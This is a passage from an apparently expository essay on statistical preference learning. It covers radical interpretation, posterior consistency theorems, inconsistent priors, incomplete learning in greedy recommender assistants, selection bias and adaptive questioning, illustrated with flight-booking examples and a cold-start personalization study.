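The customer who always takes the more expensive flight may like such flights or may fall for high prices, and her history of choices would look the same in either case. An assistant that recommends the more expensive flight is always wrong in the second case, while one that chooses by coin toss is wrong half the time in both. Alpay and Alpay propose that a system in this position should report that the question is unresolved. They distinguish this from recommending that the user wait, since waiting is also an action that the user may or may not want.

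They list reliable statements of preference from the user, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible as remedies. Interventions work when the worlds differ in what the user would do in some situation missing from the archive. An assistant can then learn a lot by offering a new kind of flight. Interventions don't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the learner already knows what the user would do in every situation. The other two remedies help there, but to know that a statement is reliable or a restriction is justified, the learner has to know something about planners that it can't learn from behaviour.

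### Charity

Philosophers studied this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, including how he would move in any circumstances and what goes on in his brain. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer relies on principles that limit which interpretations are acceptable. Two of them supply what the flight example lacks.

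The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, which excludes the perverse pair. The Principle of Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which in practice means roughly what we would believe and desire in his place. This counts against the tailored pair, since few of us would want the more expensive flight merely because it costs more. Charity also allows for understandable errors. If airlines had always given Karl better seats at higher prices, we should expect him to take a high price as a sign of comfort, as he does under the reasonable pair.

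Lewis takes the principle of charity from Donald Davidson, who wanted an interpreter to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that interpreters don't need charity to attribute beliefs. He argues that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds couldn't arise, yet they do.

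For Lewis, these principles belong to the common-sense theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning, so something that broke them badly enough would have no beliefs or desires at all. If this is right, data about Karl could show that he has no beliefs or desires, but could not refute the principles. Elliott stresses in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis required only "near-enough" rationality, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

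Even if people chose perfectly rationally, their choices wouldn't be enough to identify their beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, examine Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person's preferences reveal only the product of how probable they think something is and how much they want it. Suppose a more expensive flight comes with a chance of an upgrade. A traveller who values the upgrade at 500 dollars and expects to get it one time in ten will pay as much for that chance as a traveller who values it at 100 dollars and expects to get it half the time. An interpreter could tell these two apart by offering them a guaranteed upgrade. In Jeffrey's theory, however, some ambiguity of this kind usually remains even if the interpreter knows every choice the person would make. Other theories remove it, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson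 argue that they do so by imposing requirements that no one meets, or by using information that physical facts don't provide.

### Whether there is one true preference

Posterior consistency assumes that the person has a true preference, θ₀, for the learner to find. If the person's behaviour and all reasonable principles still leave several candidates for θ₀, either the learner is missing something or the person has no single true preference.

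Lewis wrote that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations of Karl fitted all the known constraints perfectly, this would show only that we hadn't found all the constraints. W. V. O. Quine drew the opposite conclusion about language. In his best-known example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and the word could equally well mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

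Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison suits some of the ambiguities in preference inference, such as the scale of a single person's utilities, where the learner loses nothing by identifying only the equivalence class. It doesn't suit the ambiguity between a preference and its opposite, because they lead to opposite choices of flight.

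Lewis allowed for people whom no interpretation fits perfectly, such as a compulsive thief with confused desires. A customer who always buys the more expensive ticket, always regrets it and defends it when friends object may be another example. One interpretation explains her bookings better and another explains her regrets better, and there may be no fact about which ticket she really prefers. The same would be true of anyone who makes up a preference just to answer a question. For such people, a posterior that converges on a single preference overstates how definite their preferences are.

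## When there are infinitely many possible preferences

A finite list of candidates can't include every preference a person might have. The amount a traveller would pay to save an hour could be any number of dollars, and their liking for the cheaper flight could vary with its departure time along any curve. The proof for finite lists doesn't cover these cases, because it adds up the odds of each rival preference relative to the true one.

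Under a continuous prior, the true preference θ₀ has probability zero, so the prior odds against it are infinite. The learner has to compare regions of preferences instead. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* writes the posterior probability of a region A as J_A / J. J_A is the integral over A of each preference's likelihood ratio against θ₀, weighted by the prior, and J is the same integral over all preferences.

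If A is everything outside some neighbourhood of θ₀, consistency requires J_A / J to go to zero. The likelihood ratio of any single distinguishable rival still goes to zero. But in a rich enough collection, there are always some rivals that fit the observed choices better than θ₀ does, because they happen to match the noise. J_A can then stay large even though no single rival fits well for long.

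### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob published a remarkably general answer in 1949, with hardly a sketch of a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies the details. The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a distribution P_θ that depends on the preference θ. Here one observation is a set of options, arriving at random, together with the user's choice. There are two main premises:

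- Measurability: the probability that P_θ gives to any event is a measurable function of θ. This is a technical condition that ordinary choice models meet.
- Identifiability: different preferences imply different distributions.

The preferences and the observations must also belong to reasonably well-behaved spaces, such as lists of real numbers or the usual spaces of functions. The posterior is then consistent at every preference in some set that has prior probability 1.

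The proof uses martingales rather than KL divergence. Suppose θ is drawn from the learner's own prior, and an endless history of choices is then drawn from P_θ. For any region B of preferences, the learner's probability for B is a martingale, because its expected value after the next choice, given the history so far, is its current value. With probability one, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 can't swing back and forth by a fixed amount forever, so it converges. Its limit is the probability of B given the entire endless history.

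That history reveals θ, because the observed frequencies determine P_θ by the law of large numbers, and P_θ determines θ by identifiability. So the limit is 1 if θ lies in B and 0 if it doesn't. To prove the theorem, the argument is repeated for a countable collection of regions, chosen so that every neighbourhood of θ contains a region that includes θ. Miller says the difficult part is showing that the rule for recovering θ from an endless history is measurable, which requires a deep theorem about sets.

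The weakness of Doob's theorem is that it guarantees consistency only on a set of preferences with prior probability 1, which may not include a person's true preference. Suppose a travel company is certain that every customer would pay exactly 40 dollars to save an hour. The theorem applies, but the posterior is consistent only at 40 dollars. All other values have prior probability zero because the company ruled them out.

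Miller thinks this objection misses the point because nobody has to choose such a prior. If preferences are finite lists of numbers, and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But he accepts that the theorem can't establish consistency at any particular preference. He also accepts that when preferences are infinite-dimensional, as curves are, the set of exceptions can be very large even for a prior that seems well chosen.

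Doob's conclusion can also fail when occasions differ. In an example from *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, a user's i-th rating is noisy with mean θxᵢ, where the xᵢ are known numbers whose squares have a finite sum. By Shepp's criterion, no two values of θ can then be distinguished with certainty, even from an endless history. Being able to distinguish every pair of preferences doesn't automatically guarantee Doob's conclusion either. Apart from a set of preferences with prior probability zero, each preference needs its own set of endless histories that has probability 1 under that preference and doesn't overlap with any other preference's set. With uncountably many preferences, it can be very hard to prove this stronger condition from the fact that every pair can be distinguished.

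### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 concerns a particular true preference, so it can answer the question that Doob's leaves open. It has two conditions.

The posterior probability of the region A goes to zero exponentially fast, with probability one, if two conditions hold. First, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of preferences whose KL divergence from θ₀ is below ε. Second, there must be a test, based on some fixed number of choices, that is more likely to reject θ₀ when the user's preference is in A than when it is θ₀, by at least the same positive margin for every preference in A.

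The condition on the prior keeps J from shrinking too fast. A preference whose divergence from θ₀ is below ε loses at most about ε nats per choice, so J stays above roughly e^(−εn) times the prior probability of all such preferences. Suppose a customer takes the cheaper flight with probability 0.8, and the assistant's prior for that probability is uniform between 0 and 1. Values from about 0.74 to 0.85 have a divergence below 0.01 and hold 11% of the prior, so J stays above about 0.11 × e^(−0.01n). The same argument works for any ε, so J shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

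Repeating the test on fresh blocks of choices reduces its error rate exponentially for every preference in A at once. This limits how well A as a whole can fit the data, so J_A also shrinks exponentially. In the flight example, if A contains every probability more than 0.1 away from 0.8, it's enough to check whether the customer's share of cheap flights is within 0.05 of 0.8.

Without prior probability near the truth, the posterior may not settle anywhere. Suppose the assistant considers only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, for the probability that the customer chooses the cheaper flight, and the customer picks at random. Each cheaper flight multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four and each faster one divides them by four, so the log-odds follow a balanced random walk. The assistant will become 99% sure of one value, then 99% sure of the other, and keep switching forever. *Can a Bayesian Oracle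 Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses an example of this kind to show why its convergence result needs a positive prior on the truth.

### Priors that look reasonable and fail

Giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of every preference is not enough to guarantee consistency, as David Freedman showed in 1963. *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* (Coram and Lalley, 2006) describes his example, a prior over distributions on the natural numbers. The prior gives positive probability to every open set, but the posterior is consistent only on a set of the first category, which is very small in the topological sense. The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) adds that Freedman later found typical priors to be inconsistent at typical truths when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. However, a special class called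 tail-free priors is consistent everywhere.

In a simplified example of the failure, a listener has an infinite catalogue and plays song k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The learner gives half its prior to a flatter rival, which predicts song k with probability ¼ × (¾)ᵏ⁻¹. It spreads the other half over candidates that match the listener's tastes up to song N and give every later song probability zero, with prior weights proportional to exp(−4^N). As N grows, these candidates get arbitrarily close to the truth, so every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But the listener sometimes plays those later songs, so each candidate's KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

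After n plays, the highest song number so far is typically around log₂ n, which eliminates every candidate with a smaller N. The remaining candidates have a prior weight of around exp(−n²). The flatter rival loses only 0.29 nats per play, or 0.29n nats in total, so the posterior converges to it.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman studied a more natural prior for yes-or-no data, which *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* also describes. Let x be the time of day at which the cheaper flight leaves, and let f(x) be the probability that the customer takes it. Under this prior, the level k is random, the day is divided into 2ᵏ equal slots, and each slot has its own probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose level k has prior probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. This prior includes customers who don't care about the time of day, and it can approximate any curve.

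It fails for a customer who picks at random, so that f is ½ all day. At a level with more than n² slots, nearly every choice falls in a slot of its own. Each slot's value is drawn uniformly, with an average of ½, so the level predicts each of these choices exactly as well as the truth does. Level 0, which has a single slot, contains the truth, but it spreads its prior over many wrong values, which lowers the probability it gives the whole history by a factor of about √n. The levels with more than n² slots have a total prior weight of about n^(−0.3), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so the posterior comes to favor them. In a typical history, the odds for many slots over one are roughly 20 to 1 after 100 choices and 60 to 1 after 10,000. The assistant becomes more and more certain that a customer with no preference has strong opinions that change from minute to minute.

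Replacing 0.9ᵏ with 0.5ᵏ (and adjusting the constant) fixes this, because the weight of the fine levels then falls like 1/n². The problem also disappears if the customer takes the cheaper flight 80% of the time all day. The fine levels still give each choice a probability of ½, so their log-likelihood falls behind that of the true curve by an average of 0.19 nats per choice. Coram and Lalley prove a similar result for a prior that places the jumps in the curve at random times. The posterior is consistent at every curve except possibly the constant ½, which is the prior's average, as long as the prior gives positive probability to arbitrarily large numbers of jumps.

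Schwartz's condition on the prior holds at that constant, since level 0 gives positive probability to values close to ½. Schwartz's theorem also requires a test that separates the constant from all the wildly varying curves together, and no such test exists here. Such tests always exist if the learner cares only about averages over each hour, and the assistant does get those averages right. As Coram and Lalley note, stronger kinds of consistency also require that the prior not be too diffuse. The assistant's predictions for new flights stay close to 50%, so an observer who checked only its forecasts would see nothing wrong.

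### Weights and Gaussian processes

Consistency is easy to establish when finitely many weights describe a person's preferences. In the logit model, a small change in the weights changes the choice probabilities only slightly, so a prior with positive density everywhere gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood. If the weights are bounded and the options vary enough to identify them, suitable tests also exist. The posterior is then consistent at every possible set of weights.

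A learner can avoid assuming a formula for the utility function by putting a Gaussian process prior on it. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of similar options are correlated. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) combines this prior with several choice models. If the user never makes mistakes, the likelihood is 1 for utility functions that agree with every choice and 0 for the rest, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that agree. Error-free choices don't show how strong a preference is, so at best the posterior can converge on the order of the options.

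Noisy choices can do better, and statisticians have proved consistency for Gaussian process priors in closely related yes-or-no problems. According to *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, these proofs construct the tests directly because the probability that a Gaussian process gives to a small neighbourhood of a function is hard to calculate. The kernel determines which preferences the prior supports. A linear kernel produces only linear utilities, so it cannot represent a traveller who prefers a two-hour layover to a shorter or longer one.

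### Recovering a preference without a prior

Economists have approached the same question without priors. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob one pair of alternatives after another. After each choice, she picks any preference that agrees with all his choices so far. The three economists ask under what conditions her picks must converge to Bob's true preference, no matter which consistent preferences she picks.

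The result requires Bob's preferences to be continuous. If he strictly prefers flight A to flight B, he must also prefer flights sufficiently similar to A over flights sufficiently similar to B. Without this, Alice could learn nothing from his choices about flights she never offered. The flights she offers must also eventually come close to every possible flight, and she must eventually have Bob choose between every two flights she uses.

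Alice also has to exclude preferences with thick regions of indifference, since someone who is indifferent between everything could have made any choices. Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be *locally strict*. If Bob likes one flight at least as much as another, some change to one or both of them, however small a change Alice insists on, must make him strictly prefer the first. Finally, the class of preferences Alice considers must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.

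Their example of what happens otherwise also works with legroom, measured from 0 to 1. Bob always prefers more. Under a rival preference, zero legroom is as good as the maximum, each extra bit is worse up to some tiny amount, and more is better from there on. If Alice never offers exactly zero, then for any finite set of Bob's choices, there is a rival that fits them all. As the tiny amount shrinks, the rivals converge to a preference for which zero legroom is as good as any other amount. The preferences Alice infers could converge to that one too, and she would never learn that Bob dislikes having no legroom.

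Assuming that more legroom is always strictly better rules these rivals out. Chambers and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this kind of monotonicity and a weak form of transitivity together make the class closed and locally strict. For flights, it would be enough to assume that being both cheaper and faster makes a flight strictly better. Offering a customer such an obvious choice reveals almost nothing, but building the answer into the model constrains what else the learner can infer.

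The result carries over to a Bayesian learner whose user makes no mistakes. Such a learner gives probability only to preferences that agree with every choice. If some of these always remained outside a given neighbourhood of the true preference, Alice could keep picking them and never converge, which would contradict the result. So eventually all of them, and therefore the whole posterior, lie inside the neighbourhood. The prior can have any shape, as long as it is confined to the class and always gives positive probability to the set of preferences that fit the choices so far.

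Chambers and colleagues also allow Bob to make mistakes. They assume that Alice draws the alternatives at random, that Bob is almost never indifferent between them, and that he is more likely to choose the one he prefers than the other. Alice picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices, and her picks converge in probability to his true preference. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or which choices are hard, whereas a Bayesian learner needs a complete model of how he chooses.

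Their guaranteed rate is slow. For lotteries over three prizes, with mistakes that become more common as the lotteries get closer in value, halving the error in the inferred preference multiplies their upper bound on the number of choices needed by about a million. A learner with a correct parametric model usually needs only about four times as many choices. Alice's method may do much better in practice than the upper bound suggests.

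Recovering someone's preferences still doesn't guarantee recovering their utilities. If u represents Bob's preference, so do u/2, u/3 and so on, and these converge to a utility of zero for everything. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, show that recovery can fail even when the utility representation is unique in theory. The paper also shows that if the alternatives are bets for money, and Bob prefers any bet that pays more in every state of the world, then data that recover his preferences also recover his utilities. If he maximises subjective expected utility, the data recover both his beliefs and how much he values money. The version of this result that allows for mistakes requires Bob to choose the better option more often than the worse one by more than some fixed margin, which the logit model violates when two options are nearly equal.

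### Assuming the hard part

Some researchers who analyze reinforcement learning assume consistency instead of proving it. In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) study a learner that repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. They assume that some estimator converges to the true environment, then use Doob's theorem to conclude that the posterior does too, for almost every environment. Their bound on the learner's regret includes a constant, T₀, for the time before the posterior has settled. They warn that T₀ can be large enough to dominate the bound in practice.

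Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, do the same for a learner that sees only which of two trajectories a person prefers. They assume outright that the posterior is consistent. Unlike earlier bounds, theirs doesn't depend on how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward. They attribute this to the consistency assumption, since a posterior could never converge if people answered at random. But noisier answers still take longer to learn from, and in their bound that delay can only appear in another constant, T₀.

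Taken literally, the assumption is also false for many priors. Comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal potential shaping, so the posterior can't converge to the true rewards unless the prior already excludes the shaped alternatives. This failure to converge may not hurt the learner's performance.

### Certain of success

Doob's theorem has an odd consequence. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian learner who accepts its premises is certain that its posterior will converge to the truth. Belot argued in "Bayesian Orgulity" (2013) that this counts against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

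Belot considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as eventually repeating itself. He shows that if the learner is open-minded, meaning that further data could always lead it to either verdict, the sequences on which it succeeds are rare in the topological sense, like the truths at which Freedman's prior is consistent. Yet the learner must be certain that it will succeed. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, he makes a similar case about calibration, which requires, for example, that it rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. He adds that a pragmatic statistician needn't worry about this, because his objection is to Bayesianism as an account of what rationality requires.

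Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that the topological standard of modesty also requires immodest beliefs. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of ones keeps returning to nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Anyone who matched their beliefs to this standard would have to be certain that a customer's share of cheap flights will swing between almost none and almost all for as long as the customer keeps flying. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether people with rival opinions would resolve their disagreements in response to new facts.

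Simon Huttegger (2015) argues that most of the worry disappears if we read convergence as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. Brian Weatherson (2015) thinks Belot's argument succeeds against learners who assign exact probabilities, and takes this as a reason to represent beliefs with sets of probability functions instead.

Adam Elga (2016) points out that the theorem relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities in an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A Bayesian who doesn't think rationality requires this rule is free to doubt that they will converge. Philosophers are still working out how much of the convergence depends on the rule, as in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

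Belot's charge applies literally to the assistant that divides the day into slots. By Doob's theorem, it is certain in advance that it will discover how its customer's choices depend on the time of day. Yet it fails for customers who choose at random, an ordinary way to behave to which its prior gives probability zero. None of the four replies would help those customers, but changing 0.9ᵏ to 0.5ᵏ would. We can find that out by checking consistency at the particular preferences that real customers might have.

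## When the learner shapes the history

The theorems of Doob and Schwartz assume that sets of options arrive at random, whatever the learner currently believes. But recommenders and assistants choose what the user sees, usually based on what they have already inferred, and then use the user's response to make the next choice. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how biases build up in this loop, with popular items becoming increasingly dominant while others stay obscure. A longer history isn't necessarily more informative, because the learner can fill it with questions whose answers no longer distinguish the remaining candidates.

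### An assistant that stops asking

Suppose a travel assistant shows its customer one flight per trip, either a cheap one or a fast one, and the customer accepts or rejects it. Every customer accepts the cheap flight with probability 0.6. A speed-first customer accepts the fast flight with probability 0.8, and a price-first customer accepts it with probability 0.2. The assistant is given these probabilities and always shows the flight it estimates the customer is more likely to accept.

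If the assistant assigns probability q to speed-first, its predicted probability that the customer will accept the fast flight is 0.2 + 0.6q. This is above 0.6 only if q is above 2/3. When q is lower, the assistant shows the cheap flight. The customer's answer is then equally likely under both preferences, so q doesn't change, and the assistant shows the cheap flight on every later trip.

Suppose the assistant starts at 3 to 1 for speed-first, and so shows the fast flight. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by four and each rejection divides them by four. If rejections ever outnumber acceptances, which can happen on the first flight, the odds fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and the assistant shows only cheap flights from then on. For a speed-first customer, the chance of this is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. These customers accept 60% of the cheap flights but would have accepted 80% of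 the fast ones. For the other three-quarters, the assistant becomes certain that they are speed-first.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a rule like this fails. Their learner fits its model by least squares instead of Bayes' rule, and always picks the option that looks best. With a finite list of possible models, it can get stuck on an inferior option forever exactly when there is a *decoy*, a wrong model that ranks an inferior option first and correctly predicts that option's results. Price-first is a decoy for a speed-first customer because it ranks the cheap flight first and correctly predicts that the customer will accept it 60% of the time. Speed-first is not a decoy for a price-first customer, because it ranks the fast flight first and predicts 80% acceptance, and the customer's many rejections soon show that this prediction is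 wrong.

The probability of getting stuck may be very small, but decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues find them in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. The rule can still succeed in such problems if the circumstances of each decision vary enough. If cheap flights keep selling out, the assistant sometimes has to show a fast one, and will eventually learn what its customer wants. Without such variation, a whole market can get stuck. In the model of *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), buyers end up learning about some firms and never searching the others again.

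### Incomplete learning

The assistant fails partly because it is short-sighted. When the probability of speed-first is 43%, showing one more fast flight would lower the chance of an acceptance from 60% to 46%, but it might show that the customer is speed-first. An assistant that plans ahead, and counts each trip 0.9 times as much as the one before, would take that risk. After another rejection, the probability of speed-first falls to 16%. A further trial would then lower the chance of acceptance by 0.31, and even if it fully revealed the customer's preference, the expected gain on all later trips would be only 0.28. So this assistant also gives up on some speed-first customers, but on one in sixteen instead of one in four. A more patient assistant would give up on fewer, but any assistant that discounts the future will stop after enough rejections.

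Economists call this incomplete learning, and have mostly studied it in sellers who learn about demand by setting prices. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even with an optimal policy. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed the same for a seller who can choose any price in a range. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proved that beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. It also gives a class of examples in which incomplete learning is optimal.

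Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example in which a seller knows that a customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the price, here in hundreds of dollars. The two lines cross at 100 dollars, where both predict a sale half the time. The seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. When the seller gives the second, less price-sensitive line a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 100 dollars, and sales stop providing evidence about which line is correct.

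Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's probability can approach 2/3 but never cross it. If the seller starts at even odds, the probability always settles at 2/3 when the second line is true, and does so half the time when the first is true. On average, the seller therefore has a 75% chance of never learning which line is true. But this result depends on the shape of demand. In another of their examples, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns the truth exponentially fast.

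Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain why a learner's beliefs can drift towards a point where learning stops. Near that point, the learner's actions are nearly uninformative, so its beliefs move in steps roughly proportional to the remaining distance. A step that halves the distance, followed by one that increases it by half, leaves three-quarters of the original distance, so beliefs that move both towards and away from the point can still get closer and closer to it.

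Two papers from December 2026 extend the problem to a learner with infinitely many candidates. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner that chooses a number x and observes an outcome equal to α + βx plus noise. In a news app, x might be the amount of sport in a user's feed, and the outcome might be the time the user spends reading. The learner knows the form of the model and has a normal prior over α and β. Each observation increases the precision of its estimate of β by roughly D², where D is the gap between the new x and the average of the earlier ones. The learner can learn β only if the sum of these squares is infinite, much as in Shepp's criterion.

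If x depends smoothly on the learner's beliefs, the sum is usually finite, because x settles as the beliefs do and the gaps shrink too fast. Kaji and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the learner has no chance of learning the true parameters, and that its estimate of β settles on a wrong value. These conditions cover many automated systems that maximise an immediate objective. The same researchers prove a similar result in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) for learners that plan ahead optimally, with any discount factor below 1. Variation outside the learner's control could change the conclusion.

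This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the endless history no longer reveals the preference. Unlike the learners Belot complained about, an optimal learner in Part II can be certain in advance that it will fail and still have no reason to change its policy.

### Asking infinitely often

*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2018) gives a condition for avoiding this. Each option has an unknown quality, and measuring an option gives a noisy reading of its quality alone. The prior density covers a bounded range and stays above some positive number throughout it. If the learner measures an option infinitely often, the posterior for its quality converges to the truth with probability one. If the learner measures an option only finitely often, the posterior probability of every range of its possible qualities stays above some positive number, however much the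 learner measures the other options.

Russo also points out that Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior, eventually gives almost all its measurements to the option that looks best, so it needs a huge number of them to establish that no other option is better. His "top-two" rules split the measurements between the apparent best option and a strong challenger. With an even split, the probability the learner assigns to a wrong option being best falls exponentially, at no less than half the fastest possible rate. A recommender that split evenly would show users its second choice about half the time.

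The convergence theorem of Bonilla and colleagues likewise assumes that the learner asks about each ambiguous pair of variables infinitely often. They don't prove that their method of choosing questions ensures this, and they suggest forcing some exploration if necessary. The theorem also assumes that every repeated answer is an independent draw. A real expert would probably remember and repeat the last answer, in which case asking again would add little.

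### When selection biases the posterior

It may seem suspicious that the learner chooses its own evidence, but this does not bias a Bayesian posterior by itself. The probability of a history under preference θ is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(hₙ | θ) = Π P(Oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) × P(cᵢ | Oᵢ, θ).

The first factor is the probability that the learner offers the options Oᵢ after the earlier history, and the second is the probability of the user's choice from them. The learner doesn't know θ, so its rule for picking options can depend only on the history (and perhaps on coin flips). The first factor is therefore the same for every preference and cancels when the learner compares two preferences. This is why Harrison and colleagues use the same updating formula for every pricing policy.

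The stuck assistant's 43% is also exactly right as a probability. If three-quarters of all customers are speed-first, then 43% of those whom the assistant stops offering fast flights are speed-first. Simple averages of customers' choices are less reliable, because the assistant stops offering fast flights as soon as rejections outnumber acceptances by one. At that point, every customer's record shows mostly rejections, even if the customer would accept 80% of fast flights.

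Bias does arise if the learner is wrong about what the user saw. Return to the customer who chooses between two flights, and takes the cheaper one with probability 0.8 if price-first and 0.4 if speed-first. Suppose a booking site hides the faster flight half the time, at random, but the assistant's log contains only the bookings. A speed-first customer then books the cheaper flight 70% of the time, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An assistant that assumes both flights were always visible gains

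0.7 ln 2 + 0.3 ln(1/3) ≈ 0.16 nats

per booking in favour of price-first, and becomes certain of the wrong preference. If the log showed which flights were on offer, the forced bookings would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and do no harm.

Users who answer only when they care cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant keeps booking cheap flights and asks for feedback. A price-first customer is happy with 80% of them and a speed-first customer with 40%. Both report every bad flight but only a quarter of the good ones, so half of the price-first customer's reports are complaints. An assistant that treats those reports as a random sample of flights gains about 0.20 nats of evidence per report that this customer is speed-first, which is again wrong.

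The assistant can correct for this by including silence in the choice model. A price-first customer stays silent after 60% of flights and a speed-first customer after 30%, so each silence favours price-first by 2 to 1. This is the same ratio as for a good report, and the assistant learns as quickly as if the customer had reported on every flight. However, it needs to know how often each kind of customer reports.

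### Choosing the most informative question

A learner that controls the questions can also use them to learn faster. The usual method is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the preference. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average of −ln(probability). Bonilla and colleagues calculate the gain from the possible answers, which is easier than working with all the possible preferences:

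gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the preference were known.

Take an assistant at even odds between price-first and speed-first that considers asking the customer to choose between the cheaper and the faster flight.

1. Price-first predicts the cheaper flight with probability 0.8 and speed-first with 0.4, so the assistant's own prediction is 0.6.
2. The entropy of a 60–40 prediction is 0.673 nats.
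3. If the assistant knew the preference, the entropy would be 0.500 for price-first and 0.673 for speed-first, an average of 0.587.
4. The expected gain is 0.673 − 0.587, or about 0.086 nats.

The posterior gives the same result. The assistant's entropy starts at 0.693. Its probability for price-first has a 60% chance of rising to 2/3 and a 40% chance of falling to 1/4, so its average entropy afterwards is 0.607.

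Subtracting the second term removes unpredictability that has nothing to do with the user's preference. The choice between two departure gates therefore has an expected gain of zero, although its entropy is 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two options. Offering the fast flight, which the stuck assistant no longer does, would be much more informative. At even odds, the customer's response would have an expected gain of 0.19 nats.

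A learner that always asks the question with the highest expected gain can't get stuck as the assistant did if it has a finite list of candidates, a correct choice model and the freedom to repeat questions. The total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the expected gain from the best available question must shrink to zero. If the posterior settled while two distinguishable candidates both had positive probability, a question that distinguishes them would still have a positive expected gain, which contradicts this.

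### Five questions for a new user

In practice, an assistant may be able to ask only a few questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* tests a learner that can ask five. Its method, CAPE, first learns from the complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user how they like things explained, updates its posterior after each answer, and predicts the user's whole profile. The language model GPT-4.1 uses the predicted profile to answer the user's problem.

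The experiment simulated 50 users for each of 100 problems in each of four subjects. CAPE covered 15 possible preferences per problem, while a typical user cared about only two to four. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the answers matched the users' true preferences. The ratings were scaled so that 0% is an answer written without any information about the user and 100% is one written with the user's full profile. The main competitor was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions, while CAPE's model of users has about 12,000 parameters.

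| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

CAPE also needed fewer questions. The reinforcement learner needed 2.5 times as many to match it in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, the reinforcement learner did worse after fifteen questions than CAPE did after one. An earlier version of the study, *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, reported a three- to fivefold reduction in questions.

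One reason is that the reinforcement learner made little use of the answers. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE's next question differed in 39% to 62% of cases, compared with 0% to 28% for the reinforcement learner. In one example, one user liked a conversational tone and another disliked it. CAPE then asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, while the reinforcement learner asked both about academic citations, on which neither had a preference.

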